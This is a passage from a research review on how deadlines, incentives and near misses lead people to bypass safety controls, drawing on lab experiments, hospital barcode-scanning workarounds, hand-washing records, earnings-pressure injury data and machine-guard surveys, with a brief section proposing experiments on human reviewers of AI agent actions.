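Each participant rolled a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top and was paid according to the number they reported. Only the participant could see the die, so the researchers couldn't identify individual liars. But honest reports should average about 3.5, and a group average well above that suggests lying. In the first experiment, 72 students rolled three times and were supposed to report the first roll. Reports averaged 4.56 among students who had to answer within 20 seconds and 3.87 among those with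 no time limit. In the second experiment, another 72 students rolled once. Reports averaged 4.38 with an eight-second limit and 3.42 without one, so the students with unlimited time showed no sign of lying.

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) challenged the conclusion in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, using a modified version of the task. Shalvi's team replied in *Honesty requires time* that the critics had changed too much for a fair comparison, including the number of sides on the die and the number of times each person reported. The team conceded that the immediate response may be honest in some settings.

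*Does Honesty Require Time?* (van der Cruyssen and colleagues, 2020) addressed this dispute by repeating the second experiment twice, with more people and an analysis publicly registered in advance. With 428 participants, the correlation between time pressure and cheating was 0.05, which means that time pressure explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in cheating. This version could be criticised for testing people in large groups, so the team ran another with small groups and 297 participants, and found a correlation of 0.03. The team calculated that the first result was about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one, and the second about 10 times.

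Time pressure might still matter in some circumstances. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) had 1,389 people play a game in which they could gain by deceiving someone else, and found that they were more honest under time pressure. One explanation is that people have an impulse against cheating a particular person but not against cheating a research budget. A meta-analysis of 73 studies gave this idea some support. People pushed to act on intuition had 46% higher odds of dishonesty when the victim was abstract, but there was no clear difference when the victim was a specific person. However, many of the studies used methods other than time limits, such as tiring people out first, and some of those methods have replicated poorly.

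Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested this explanation with another preregistered die-rolling experiment. They analysed reports from 764 people recruited online in China. Half had 13 seconds to roll three times and report the first roll, and the rest had no time limit. Some believed that anything they gained would come out of another participant's pay. Overall, 27% cheated under time pressure and 25% without it. Participants also cheated more when they thought another person would lose money (30% against 22%), the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

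The time pressure in this experiment was fairly mild. People with the time limit took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 14 for the others, and rated the pressure they felt only slightly higher (2.65 against 2.39 on a five-point scale). The results also don't rule out a moderate effect. When no other participant stood to lose, the odds of cheating were 1.17 times as high under time pressure, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.90.

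These failures to replicate are not surprising. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that only about 38% of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repetition. Nearly a fifth of the articles that reported several results had results that looked too good to be true. Bartoš coded the results by himself, and all the articles date from before 2019, so newer work may be better. The articles all used at least one of four standard tasks. Schweitzer's word game is not one of those tasks, but that experiment, which had 154 students, needs repeating too.

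On balance, a few seconds of time pressure probably has little or no general effect on honesty. But this is limited evidence about deadlines at work, because misreporting a die roll saves no time, whereas skipping a scan does save a nurse time. The die experiments test whether haste weakens people's self-control, while the pressure on the nurse comes mainly from the time the scan takes.

### Choosing between output and a safety procedure

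The plant simulator at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany makes the safe procedure slower. Participants play control-room operators who start up a wastewater plant once per simulated week, which lasts two minutes. They first learn a ten-step procedure. After 12 weeks, they read a newspaper article about an explosion at another of the company's plants and learn a safer 13-step procedure, which the company makes compulsory. The old procedure still works and produces more. Over the remaining 36 weeks, the software records every use of the old procedure as a violation, and it audits nine of those weeks.

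One large experiment with this simulator varied what its 497 participants, mostly engineering students, were paid for during nearly five hours of work. Some earned money only for the amount of water they treated, so a week with the safe procedure could bring in at most €0.80 instead of €1. Others earned half their money for output and half for following the procedure, and lost nothing by complying. The first group broke the rule an average of 7.1 times out of 36, and the second 2.8 times. Both groups had the same plant and the same rule, but their goals differed along with their pay.

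For some participants, an audit that found a violation wiped out that week's pay. With audits in a quarter of the weeks, breaking the rule gained €0.20 and cost €0.25 on average, so it lost money even without counting the risk of an explosion. But participants did not know how often audits came, and anyone who guessed fewer than one week in five would have expected to profit. Rewarding compliance instead of punishing violations made no clear difference overall, and neither did giving people detailed feedback on their steps. A company that pays only for output may therefore gain little from changing how it presents its audits.

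Brandhorst and Kluge (2022), in *Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task*, used the same simulator to study bonuses. They paid all 59 participants as much for safety as for output, so nobody lost money by following the rule. One group kept its weekly earnings. A second was promised a bonus that would round its pay up to €50 if it reached 90% of the targets for both output and safety. The third received €50 at the start and was told to repay the shortfall if it missed those targets. Average violations were 0.67 with weekly pay, 4.50 with the bonus and 3.33 with payment in advance.

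This result is strange because people who kept breaking the rule could not reach the safety target and so could not get the bonus. Brandhorst and Kluge suggest that simply having an incentive made participants try to get as much as possible, even when they had nothing to gain from a violation. That may be so, but each group had only about 20 people, so a few habitual rule-breakers could have produced much of the difference. The number of violations in the bonus group varied widely (an average of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 6.8), and the researchers had calculated that they needed 251 participants. There is stronger evidence that people break a safety rule more often when following it costs them money.

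*When the tension is rising*, which describes a further experiment with the simulator and 166 engineering students, identifies the tension people feel between work and safety as a strong driver of violations. This link is less certain than the effect of pay, because experimenters can assign pay at random but not feelings. Someone who has just broken a rule 20 times may report more tension as an excuse.

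### How people judge a lucky escape

For drift to occur, people must have an incentive to take a shortcut and also come to think it is safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how this might happen in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They defined near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure, and distinguished the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate from the statistics.

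In one experiment, people evaluated a manager whose project had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They judged the near miss as a success. If a company assesses its managers in the same way, one who skips a test and avoids failure by luck will look as competent as one who didn't need luck, and will have finished sooner.

In their second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same data on failures, then told only some of them about an earlier near miss. If only luck had prevented disaster, the near miss gave those participants no good reason to expect better odds next time. Dillon and Tinsley proposed that people nevertheless feel safer after a near miss, and so choose the riskier option.

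Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin support this, but the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People can become more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Writing "no harm resulted" in an incident report might therefore encourage the next shortcut, while describing how close the harm came might discourage it.

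This supports the part of Vaughan's theory in which a group is reassured by the absence of harm. It also suggests that greed does not explain every relaxed standard, because a person with nothing to gain can make the same mistake. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. The experiments do not reproduce the whole process of drift, because participants judge one near miss rather than watch a group adopt each departure as its new normal and pass it on to new staff.

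### What this implies for people who check AI output

None of the participants in these experiments checked an AI system's work. The results suggest what might happen when a person has to approve an AI agent's actions under a deadline, but they do not measure the error rate for that job.

Under a deadline, a reviewer could catch fewer AI errors either because they read too fast or because they approve some requests unread. Suppose two people each have an hour to review 60 requests, and every tenth request contains a serious error. One reads everything too fast and notices three of the six errors. The other reads the first 40 requests carefully, catches three of the four errors there, and approves the last 20 unread. Both finish on time with three errors caught, so counting the errors caught would not show that only the second reviewer bypassed the control.

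An experiment could distinguish them by planting known errors throughout the session and recording whether reviewers opened each request before approving it. It would also need a group with the same requests and no deadline, since tiredness alone could make people less careful near the end. If the deadline is responsible, the gap between the groups should widen as time runs out. To repeat the Bochum comparison, some reviewers could be paid by the number of requests and others partly by the errors they find. Given the Bochum result, I would expect those paid by the number of requests to approve more of them unread.

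Researchers could extend the near-miss experiments by letting a reviewer approve a harmful request without reading it, having a later safeguard block it, and varying how they describe the event to the reviewer. Reviewers may read even less afterwards if they hear that the system stopped the problem, but may start reading again if they hear that only the last safeguard prevented the damage.

### What the laboratory leaves out

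Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference in behaviour to the target or the pay, at least for the people and tasks they studied. They can't infer from it how large the difference would be at work. Schweitzer's students could gain at most $14, and the Bochum participants about €50. An engineer who delays a product may lose a promotion, which is a much stronger reason to cut a check short. But an engineer who expects real casualties also has a much stronger reason to do the check than a participant facing a simulated explosion. The low stakes could therefore make the experiments understate or exaggerate rule-breaking.

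Anonymity probably inflates the effect of goals on dishonesty in these experiments. Schweitzer and colleagues took great care to make students feel anonymous, and noted that goals may not significantly increase dishonesty where other people can see the results. Other features of the experiments may reduce the effect. Participants who work alone have no colleague to show them the usual shortcut and no supervisor to hint that the schedule comes first. They also leave after a few hours, so although a five-hour session can include 36 opportunities to break a rule, nobody inherits a relaxed standard from a predecessor.

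Researchers can't easily close this gap by running the experiment in a real plant. Brandhorst and Kluge point out that it would be unethical to change working conditions in ways that might make safety violations more common. An experiment that reduces pressure would be easier to justify. A company could relax deadlines or stop paying for output alone at some randomly chosen sites, then measure whether staff there bypass fewer controls.

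## Observation and interviews in hospitals and pharmacies

Hospital wards are a good place to observe people bypassing safety controls when a mistake could hurt someone. Nurses give medicines many times in a shift, and each dose has a written procedure, so an observer can compare what nurses do with what the procedure requires. Interviews add the reasons nurses are willing to give.

### What barcode scanning prevents

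Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) describe the full routine in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. Besides scanning the packet and the wristband, the nurse scans a badge to log in, compares the medicine labels with the patient's electronic record, and records each dose. After an alert, the nurse either corrects the mistake or overrides the alert and enters a reason.

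The aim is to get the right drug to the right patient in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, break the protection down into four steps:

1. The nurse confirms that the wristband belongs to this patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth.
2. Scanning the wristband opens the right record.
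3. Scanning the packet checks the medicine against that record.
4. The nurse finishes with one patient before starting on the next.

All of this has to happen before the patient takes the medicine, since a scan afterwards can only document the error.

The alerts do catch mistakes. In one year at four American hospitals, Koppel and colleagues counted 23,828 alerts after which staff apparently switched to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding the alert. That is nearly four per thousand scans, though nurses might have noticed some of those mistakes anyway. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* puts the reduction in administration errors at up to 54%.

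*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports a smaller reduction in errors overall but a larger one in potentially harmful errors. After a hospital introduced scanning together with automated dispensing, errors fell from 19.5% of doses to 15.8%, and potentially harmful errors from 3.0% to 0.3%. Staff still left some medicines unscanned. The error rate for those was 19.5%, the same as before the change, compared with 13.0% for scanned medicines, and they accounted for all the remaining potentially harmful errors. The study had no comparison group, and medicines that are awkward to scan may also be awkward to give correctly. Even so, it suggests that much of the benefit depends on whether nurses scan.

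### Watching 5,793 doses

In the Dutch study, three pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their medicine rounds between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's procedures. Van der Veen and colleagues found at least one workaround in 3,633 (62.7%) of the 5,793 doses they analysed, which 272 nurses gave to 1,230 patients.

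In 36% of the doses with a workaround, the nurse departed from the basic procedure, typically by not scanning at all. Another 28% involved a problem with scanning the patient, such as a missing wristband. In 11%, the nurse ignored an alert or scanned the medicine incorrectly, for instance by scanning several patients' medicines together. The rest were in other categories.

The students had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. The workarounds may still be unsafe, because 3,633 doses are too few to detect a rare harm.

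Nurses used workarounds most in the evening, with 94% of doses between 6 and 10 p.m. involving one, compared with 54% in the early morning round. Medicines that patients do not swallow, such as injections and inhalers, were somewhat more likely to involve a workaround, as were rarely used types of drug. The proportion of medicines with a barcode made no significant difference, so missing barcodes probably weren't the main problem in these hospitals.

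The differences between days of the week are harder to interpret. In the raw counts, about 70% of Sunday doses involved a workaround, as high a share as on any other day. Sunday has the lowest rate only after the model adjusts for factors including which wards and nurses the students happened to observe. The adjusted figures were significantly higher for Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. The researchers thought that nurses took more shortcuts on busy weekdays than on a quiet Sunday, but this would not explain the higher figure for Saturday.

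Experience made no significant difference. The odds of using a workaround were 1.03 times as high for nurses with at least two years' experience as for less experienced nurses (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.76). There is no sign here that nurses learn to skip scans mainly by doing so for years without a bad result, which would make workarounds more common among experienced nurses. However, the interval is wide, and a single dividing line at two years is crude. Newcomers may copy the ward's habits within their first few weeks.

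### How to read an odds ratio of 5.61

The strongest factor was the number of patients per registered nurse on the ward. With six or more, the adjusted odds ratio for a workaround was 5.61, compared with five or fewer. Because workarounds were so common, this odds ratio greatly overstates the difference in frequency and does not mean that they happened 5.6 times as often.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If $p_0$ is the chance of a workaround with five or fewer patients per nurse, the chance with six or more is

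$$p_1 = \frac{5.61\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + 5.61\,p_0}$$

so the answer depends on the baseline.

| Assumed chance with five or fewer patients | Implied chance with six or more | Times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 58% | 2.9 |
| 45% | 82% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 89% | 1.5 |

The third row is closest to the Dutch wards, where the raw share of doses with a workaround was 44.6% with five or fewer patients per nurse and 84.6% with six or more. From a baseline of 45%, "5.6 times as often" would mean workarounds in an impossible 252% of doses. The real difference is still very large, as nurses on the busier shifts gave only about 18% of doses without a workaround, instead of 55%. The estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.90 to 10.83, which at the same baseline means workarounds in anywhere from 70% to 90% of doses.

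### Whether workarounds lead to errors

An earlier study by the same team, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), reported that the odds of a medication error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If 5% of doses given without a workaround contained an error, this would imply errors in about 14% of doses given with one.

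It is less clear that the workarounds caused the errors. In 78% of the errors, the patient did not get the medicine at all. Only 8% involved a drug that nobody had ordered and 6% a wrong dose, which are the mistakes that scanning most obviously prevents. A nurse who is running out of time may both skip scans and miss doses. In that case, making her scan would not give her time to deliver the missing doses, and might leave her with less.

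### Bad equipment and missing time

Koppel and colleagues looked for causes at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners, helped one hospital analyse how the process could fail, and examined a month of override records from four hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround. Seven left out a step, one put steps in the wrong order, and seven added or altered a step. Some nurses wore copies of their patients' barcodes on their arms, and others stuck them to doorframes, supply cupboards or the scanner itself.

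They also listed 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and some medicine barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Batteries died, and the computer trolleys were too big for some rooms.

Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found similar obstacles when they reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. Eight of the studies reported workarounds. These obstacles make time pressure worse. A successful scan takes a few seconds, but a nurse whose scanner fails may have to walk down the corridor for another one while the next patient waits.

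The override records and the interviews suggest rather different causes. Nurses overrode the scan for 10.3% of medicines. For over three-quarters of these overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan, with no explanation of what was wrong. Only 35 of nearly 32,000 medicine overrides were recorded as cases where scanning was slower or harder than other methods. Yet the researchers linked that cause to 14 of the 15 workarounds. They learned about inadequate staffing from interviews and the failure analysis, and no override records supported it.

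Nurses who have to enter a reason for an override may well prefer to write "would not scan" rather than "I had no time," because blaming the barcode avoids further questions and an admission of fault. Koppel and colleagues warn that these entries are staff explanations and do not show how common each cause is. The records also omit the most convenient workaround, because a nurse who scans a copied barcode from her sleeve has no alert to override and the software treats the scan as proper.

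### How nurses justify it

*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) combined observation of Australian wards with 46 interviews and seven focus groups. Nurses were supposed to take a computer with the patient's medication record to the bedside, prepare medicines for one patient at a time, and have a second nurse at the bedside as a witness for certain drugs. Many left the computer in the corridor instead. To avoid being late, some prepared several patients' medicines together, marked each cup with a bed number on a scrap of paper or an alcohol wipe, and then took the cups round.

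One nurse defended skipping the second nurse's trip to the bedside by saying that, if they always did it, "patients would die from not getting their medications". She was exaggerating, but she also described a policy of always sending a second nurse with the more complex or dangerous medicines. Another nurse agreed that all the checks were important but wanted to know which mattered most, because there was no time for all of them. The hospital had not ranked the checks, so the nurses decided for themselves which to prioritise.

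The software's design seems to have added to the pressure at one of the two hospitals. It displayed an alert for overdue medicine beside the patient's name, where colleagues could see it and work out whose patient it was. Nurses there described the alert as a sign of personal failure, and worried about looking lazy or unable to cope. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses found it a useful reminder. Teams shared responsibility for patients at the second hospital, which could also explain the difference. But a visible alert may work as a deadline, and nurses found ways to appear to meet it. Some marked the medicine as "delayed" to clear the alert. Others gave medicines early and signed for them later, at the scheduled time, so that the record showed them as given on time.

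Staff also bypassed checks to get along with each other. Nurses who moved between wards adopted whatever shortcuts the local staff used. One nurse took it as a mark of respect when a colleague signed as a witness without watching her give the drug, because it showed trust in her competence. A nurse who insists on the check can therefore offend a colleague.

The nurses did not think the hospital would share the blame. A casual nurse pointed out that policy barred casual staff from holding the ward's keys, but managers put them in charge anyway when it suited them. If something went wrong, she expected to be "hung out to dry". An organisation in this position gets the extra output when staff bypass a control and can still discipline them for doing so.

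### How pharmacists justify it

Jones and colleagues interviewed 24 British pharmacy staff, who described 31 violations. The researchers classed 14 of these as routine shortcuts. A dispenser admitted making up a child's antibiotic without measuring the water accurately. The shop was noisy, the child was sick and the mother was upset, and hurrying seemed to be a way to help them. A temporary pharmacist asked the dispensers how they worked and assumed they were following the procedures, because nobody could read the whole folder in five minutes. Another worker skipped the questions that staff should ask before selling certain medicines because other customers were waiting to pay.

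The pharmacist who asked a patient whether a box looked familiar, instead of doing the full check, made an error. The patient said yes, but the tablets were 500 mg and should have been 850 mg. The pharmacist eventually decided that the shop was unsafe, closed it and rang the area manager, who was supportive. A second pharmacist arrived about two hours later. The first pharmacist believed that getting this help had required closing the shop. While staff kept the queue moving by skipping checks, managers had little reason to notice that the shop needed another pharmacist.

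Most of the violations described in these interviews ended well, and nobody disclosed a new case of harm. This may be partly because the researchers told participants beforehand that they would report any previously undisclosed harm to the participant's line manager. The warning was a reasonable precaution for patients, but it gave staff an obvious reason to choose harmless examples.

### When a workaround protects the patient

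Many researchers make a good case that staff should sometimes depart from a procedure even when they have time to follow it. Procedures cover the situations their writers foresaw, and a nurse sometimes faces a different one.

Several Australian nurses left the computer outside the rooms of patients with resistant bacteria, because wheeling it in and out could spread the infection. They knew this made a medication error more likely, so they compensated, in some cases by having a colleague stand at the door and read the record aloud while the nurse prepared the drug. Nurses also described patients who needed a medicine when the prescription had expired and no doctor was available, so that withholding it would have followed the rule and protected the nurse but left the patient untreated.

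*Factors contributing to healthcare professionals' adaptive capacity with hospital standardization* describes nurses who skip the count of surgical instruments in a life-threatening emergency. The count prevents surgeons from leaving something inside the patient. That risk is serious, but smaller than the risk that the patient dies during the count.

Staff can also follow every step and still fail to protect the patient. If a doctor enters a prescription in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match and the software will raise no alert. Lichtner and Dowding cite a nurse who caught such orders because she knew her patients and could tell when a drug wasn't meant for them. They worry that nurses who rely on the scanner will stop asking whether an order is right for the patient.

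Some required checks may do little good. Debono and colleagues cite research suggesting that having two nurses check a drug at the bedside adds little safety unless each checks independently. Skipping such a check would do little harm, and the hospital might do better to abolish it.

This argument has limits. Almost anyone who bypasses a control can say it was for the patient's benefit, and the dispenser with the antibiotic believed it. A well-meant workaround can also hide a loss of protection. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes a nurse who took the scanner off its noisy trolley at night so as not to wake patients. The patients slept better, but the nurse could no longer see the screen that would show a wrong patient or a wrong infusion bag. An earlier review by Debono and colleagues found few studies that measured how workarounds affected patients,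 so nobody knows what proportion of them protect patients.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Lichtner and Dowding consider a control nullified if a workaround means that any of the four verification steps no longer happens, or if the nurse ignores the alerts. Otherwise, the nurse has only changed how the check gets done. Suppose a patient's wristband has come off and is on the bedside table. If the nurse asks for the patient's name and date of birth, compares them with the band and then scans it, the check still protects the patient, although she has broken the rule. Scanning a copy of the band at the nurses' station removes that protection, but the software records the same result.

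The test is a conceptual proposal that they have not tried on a ward, and the nurses who skipped the instrument count would fail it. An observer therefore also has to ask what the patient would have lost by waiting. Debono and colleagues mention supporting evidence from a 2020 study by Tucker and others, in which workarounds that got past a system failure were associated with better outcomes for patients, and those that merely avoided a process were associated with worse ones.

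| What the worker did | Does the check still happen? | What following the rule would cost the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed identity, then scanned a loose wristband | Yes | A delay while someone fits a new band |
| Had a colleague read the record from the door of an isolation room | Mostly, if both pay attention | Little, but other patients could catch the infection |
| Skipped the instrument count in an emergency | No | Possibly their life |
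| Asked the patient whether the box looked familiar | No | A longer wait |

The observer should fill in such a table using what the worker knew at the time, not whether harm followed. It also helps to check whether the worker told a colleague or recorded what really happened, since someone protecting a patient from a faulty procedure usually has a reason to want it fixed. But fear of punishment can keep even a justified workaround secret, as the whispering nurses in Australia showed.

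### Watched nurses, local rules and busy wards

People tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. Koppel and colleagues expected this to make nurses scan more than usual, so that observers would see fewer workarounds than normally occur. The Dutch team concealed exactly what it was recording, which should have reduced the effect, and thought that what remained was small. Interview answers are probably affected more. One of the Australian nurses who denied using workarounds did so in a private interview, but agreed in a group with senior staff that they were a normal part of the job.

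The 62.7% figure also depends on each hospital's rules, because the Dutch observers counted departures from the hospital's own procedures. A hospital with stricter rules would have had more workarounds for the same behaviour. The observers gave a missing wristband and an ignored alert equal weight, and they did not count shortcuts that a hospital had already written into its procedures. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that some former workarounds may have become "best practices" before the researchers arrived.

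Workload was not assigned at random, which is the most serious limit on what the study can show about pressure. The four Dutch hospitals averaged 5, 4, 7 and 6 patients per nurse, and each used scanning software from a different supplier. A comparison of busy and quiet shifts is therefore partly a comparison of hospitals, and the busier hospitals may also have had clumsier software or laxer managers. The statistical model allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, which helps, but had no separate term for the hospital. Adjusting for measured factors cut the odds ratio for workload from 12.21 to 5.61. Unmeasured factors might reduce it further, although it would be surprising if they explained all of such a large difference.

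van der Veen and colleagues suggest relieving nurses by having pharmacy technicians give out the medicines, and call for trials to find out whether this works. If a hospital chose at random which wards got the technicians first, it could measure how much of the scanning came back once the people doing it had time. Technicians might also scan more because medicines are their main job, so it would be useful to give some other wards extra nurses instead.

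## Workplace records on pressure and on electronic monitoring

Hospitals, companies and regulators keep records that cover thousands of workers for years, far more than an observer could follow. Researchers have used these records to study whether people comply less later in a shift or when they are close to a financial target, and what changes when electronic monitoring of compliance begins. The main drawback is that the records show what a worker did, but seldom why.

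### Hand-washing over a 12-hour shift

Hospital staff should clean their hands when they enter and leave a patient's room to avoid spreading infections between patients. Each wash takes only seconds, but a nurse may have up to 100 occasions to wash in a 12-hour shift, according to a US Centers for Disease Control estimate cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*.

*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) analysed 13.7 million hand-washing opportunities among 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. The caregivers, most of them nurses, wore radio badges that recorded whether they washed their hands when entering and leaving a room. The system counted only stays of 20 seconds or longer, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Staff washed their hands on about 43% of occasions in the first hour of a shift and 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour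 shift. After statistical adjustment, Dai and colleagues estimated the average fall at 8.7 percentage points, and it was steeper when the work was more intense.

Comparing behaviour within a shift avoids one weakness of the Dutch evidence on nurse workload and scanning, which came partly from comparing different hospitals. A hospital's managers and equipment stay much the same throughout a shift, so they can't easily explain a fall during it. The time of day and the mix of tasks do change, and might explain some of the fall.

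It is less clear that the staff deliberately bypassed the control. A nurse who walks past the dispenser because three patients are waiting commits a violation, and one who is too tired to remember it makes an error, but the badge records both as a missed wash. Dai and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to fatigue, but lack of time would also make it steeper on intense shifts.

Staff washed their hands more often after a longer break between shifts, and the improvement was greater for people who had ended their previous shift with a low rate. Some of that difference may be chance, since people tend to do better after an unusually bad day anyway. A long break also helped more after a week of long hours. Hollnagel's theory predicts this recovery after rest. There is no sign that a hard week made the shortcut permanent, although the entrenchment Amalberti described might take months.

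The decline also accounts for only a few of the missed washes. Suppose a nurse has 100 occasions to wash her hands, spread evenly over the shift, and compliance falls steadily from 43% to 35%. She misses 61 of them, but she would still have missed 57 if she had kept up her first-hour rate throughout. Most missed washes therefore have causes already present in the first hour, such as habit, inconvenient dispensers or a workload too heavy from the start.

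For this reason, a widely repeated estimate by Dai and colleagues seems much too high. They extrapolated that the decline over a shift could cause 600,000 additional infections a year in the United States and up to 35,000 deaths. The CDC counted a little over 700,000 infections from all causes in acute care hospitals in 2011, and four missed washes out of 61 seem unlikely to account for most of them.

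### Injuries when a company just meets its forecast

Revenue pressure is harder to study because companies don't record how worried their managers are. Accounting researchers infer it from earnings forecasts. Financial analysts predict what a listed company will earn per share, and investors may sell their shares if it falls even slightly short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast in 2004 by one cent.

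In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched such forecasts to injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual factories, shops and warehouses between 2002 and 2011. Caskey and Ozel had 35,350 observations from 868 companies, each covering one workplace for one year, and left out financial firms and regulated industries. They divided companies into four groups:

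- those that beat the forecast by more than two cents a share
- those that met it or beat it by no more than two cents
- those that just missed it
- those that missed it by a wide margin

Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat the earnings forecast. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in that group and 3.69 in the other three groups combined.

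The comparison works because a company that just meets its target has often strained to get there. One that beats the forecast easily did not need to, and one that misses by a wide margin probably could not have closed the gap. If bad management caused both injuries and poor profits, injuries should be highest among companies that missed badly, and if booming sales overworked the staff, they should be highest among those that beat the forecast easily. A peak in injuries just above the target is difficult to explain without some effort to reach it.

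Caskey and Ozel put companies that just missed the target in the comparison group, although many of them presumably tried just as hard to meet it. If pushing staff causes injuries, this choice should make the measured difference too small, so it doesn't undermine the main result. But nobody observed which companies pushed their staff, and some companies hit the target by luck.

Two further findings suggest how the pressure may lead to injuries. Among companies that just met the forecast, injuries were higher where each employee produced more and where the company had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and safety oversight. The link with output was weak, with 10% more production per employee going with about 1% more injuries, relative to the other groups. Discretionary spending is also an imprecise measure of safety spending, because companies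 don't report their safety budgets separately and a cut in advertising would look the same.

The effect was weaker where injuries cost the company more. Among companies that just met the forecast, workplaces with a strong union presence had injury rates more than 6% lower, and those in states with high premiums for workers' compensation insurance had rates 4.8% lower. Companies that relied on government contracts, which a bad safety record can disqualify them from winning, also had fewer injuries. These results are consistent with managers deliberately weighing the cost of injuries against the benefit of meeting the forecast. Caskey and Ozel prefer a milder explanation, that managers chasing a target lose sight of safety and pay attention to it again when the cost is visible. Their data fit both explanations, and under either one, making the company pay promptly for injuries helps.

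### From injuries to broken rules

Injuries are only indirect evidence that anyone bypassed a control. People get hurt more often when they work longer hours or lift more boxes, even if they follow every procedure. Most bypasses injure nobody, so they never enter the injury log. Employers also supply the figures, and a manager desperate to meet a target might discourage staff from reporting minor injuries. The true effect would then be larger than the recorded one.

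Some later studies come closer to measuring broken rules. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Aneesh Raghunandan (2021), who found that companies that just met or beat their forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, for example by denying overtime pay. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how easily executives could travel from headquarters to each plant. Easier travel was normally associated with fewer workplace violations, but with more violations when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. This is probably because visiting executives bring their priorities with them. If so, closer supervision by executives protects a control only when those executives want it protected.

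*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially if their internal governance is weak or few workers in their industry belong to a union. Analysts based near a workplace made more difference than distant ones, and managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Safer companies might attract more analysts, but this result is compatible with the previous one even if both are causal. Analysts set targets that companies strain to reach and also question how companies reach them, so having more analysts adds questions without necessarily making the targets harder.

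### Guards on metalworking machines

A German survey asked directly about bypassed controls rather than relying on injury data. Presses and computer-controlled lathes usually have a guard that keeps hands away from moving parts, often a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. Operators can defeat the switch by bridging it or plugging in a spare key. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a report for Germany's statutory accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) asked 940 people how common this was in metalworking firms. About two-thirds of them were inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of guards, permanently or temporarily. The company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

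These are opinions, not counts of guards. The researchers considered inspecting every workplace but judged it impractical, because the metal industry's insurance associations alone had about 133,000 firms. Later publications tend to omit this distinction. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for instance, presents the 37% as something the study had shown.

When asked why people bypass guards, respondents most often mentioned time. Saving time or working faster made up 22% of the reasons they gave, time or performance pressure 14%, and higher production 7%, for a total of 43%. Convenience accounted for about 15%.

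The team also had inspectors examine 202 machines on which someone had bypassed a guard, and question the operators where possible. These cases can't show how common bypassing is, because inspectors filled in the questionnaire only after finding or hearing of a bypass, but they do show how it happens:

- It was easy. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool for it.
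- It outlasted its purpose. When operators bypassed a guard for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it bypassed for normal production in 69% of cases.
- It often had company support. Almost 60% of respondents said that their firm tolerated it, and 14% that the firm expected it. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown operators how to do it.

About a quarter of operators said that bypassing a guard let them work faster or produce more, and others wanted a clear view of the tool while it was cutting. Where operators had bypassed a guard for setting up or for automatic production, between 30% and 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that task. Most of the machines were less than ten years old, so the problem was not obsolete equipment.

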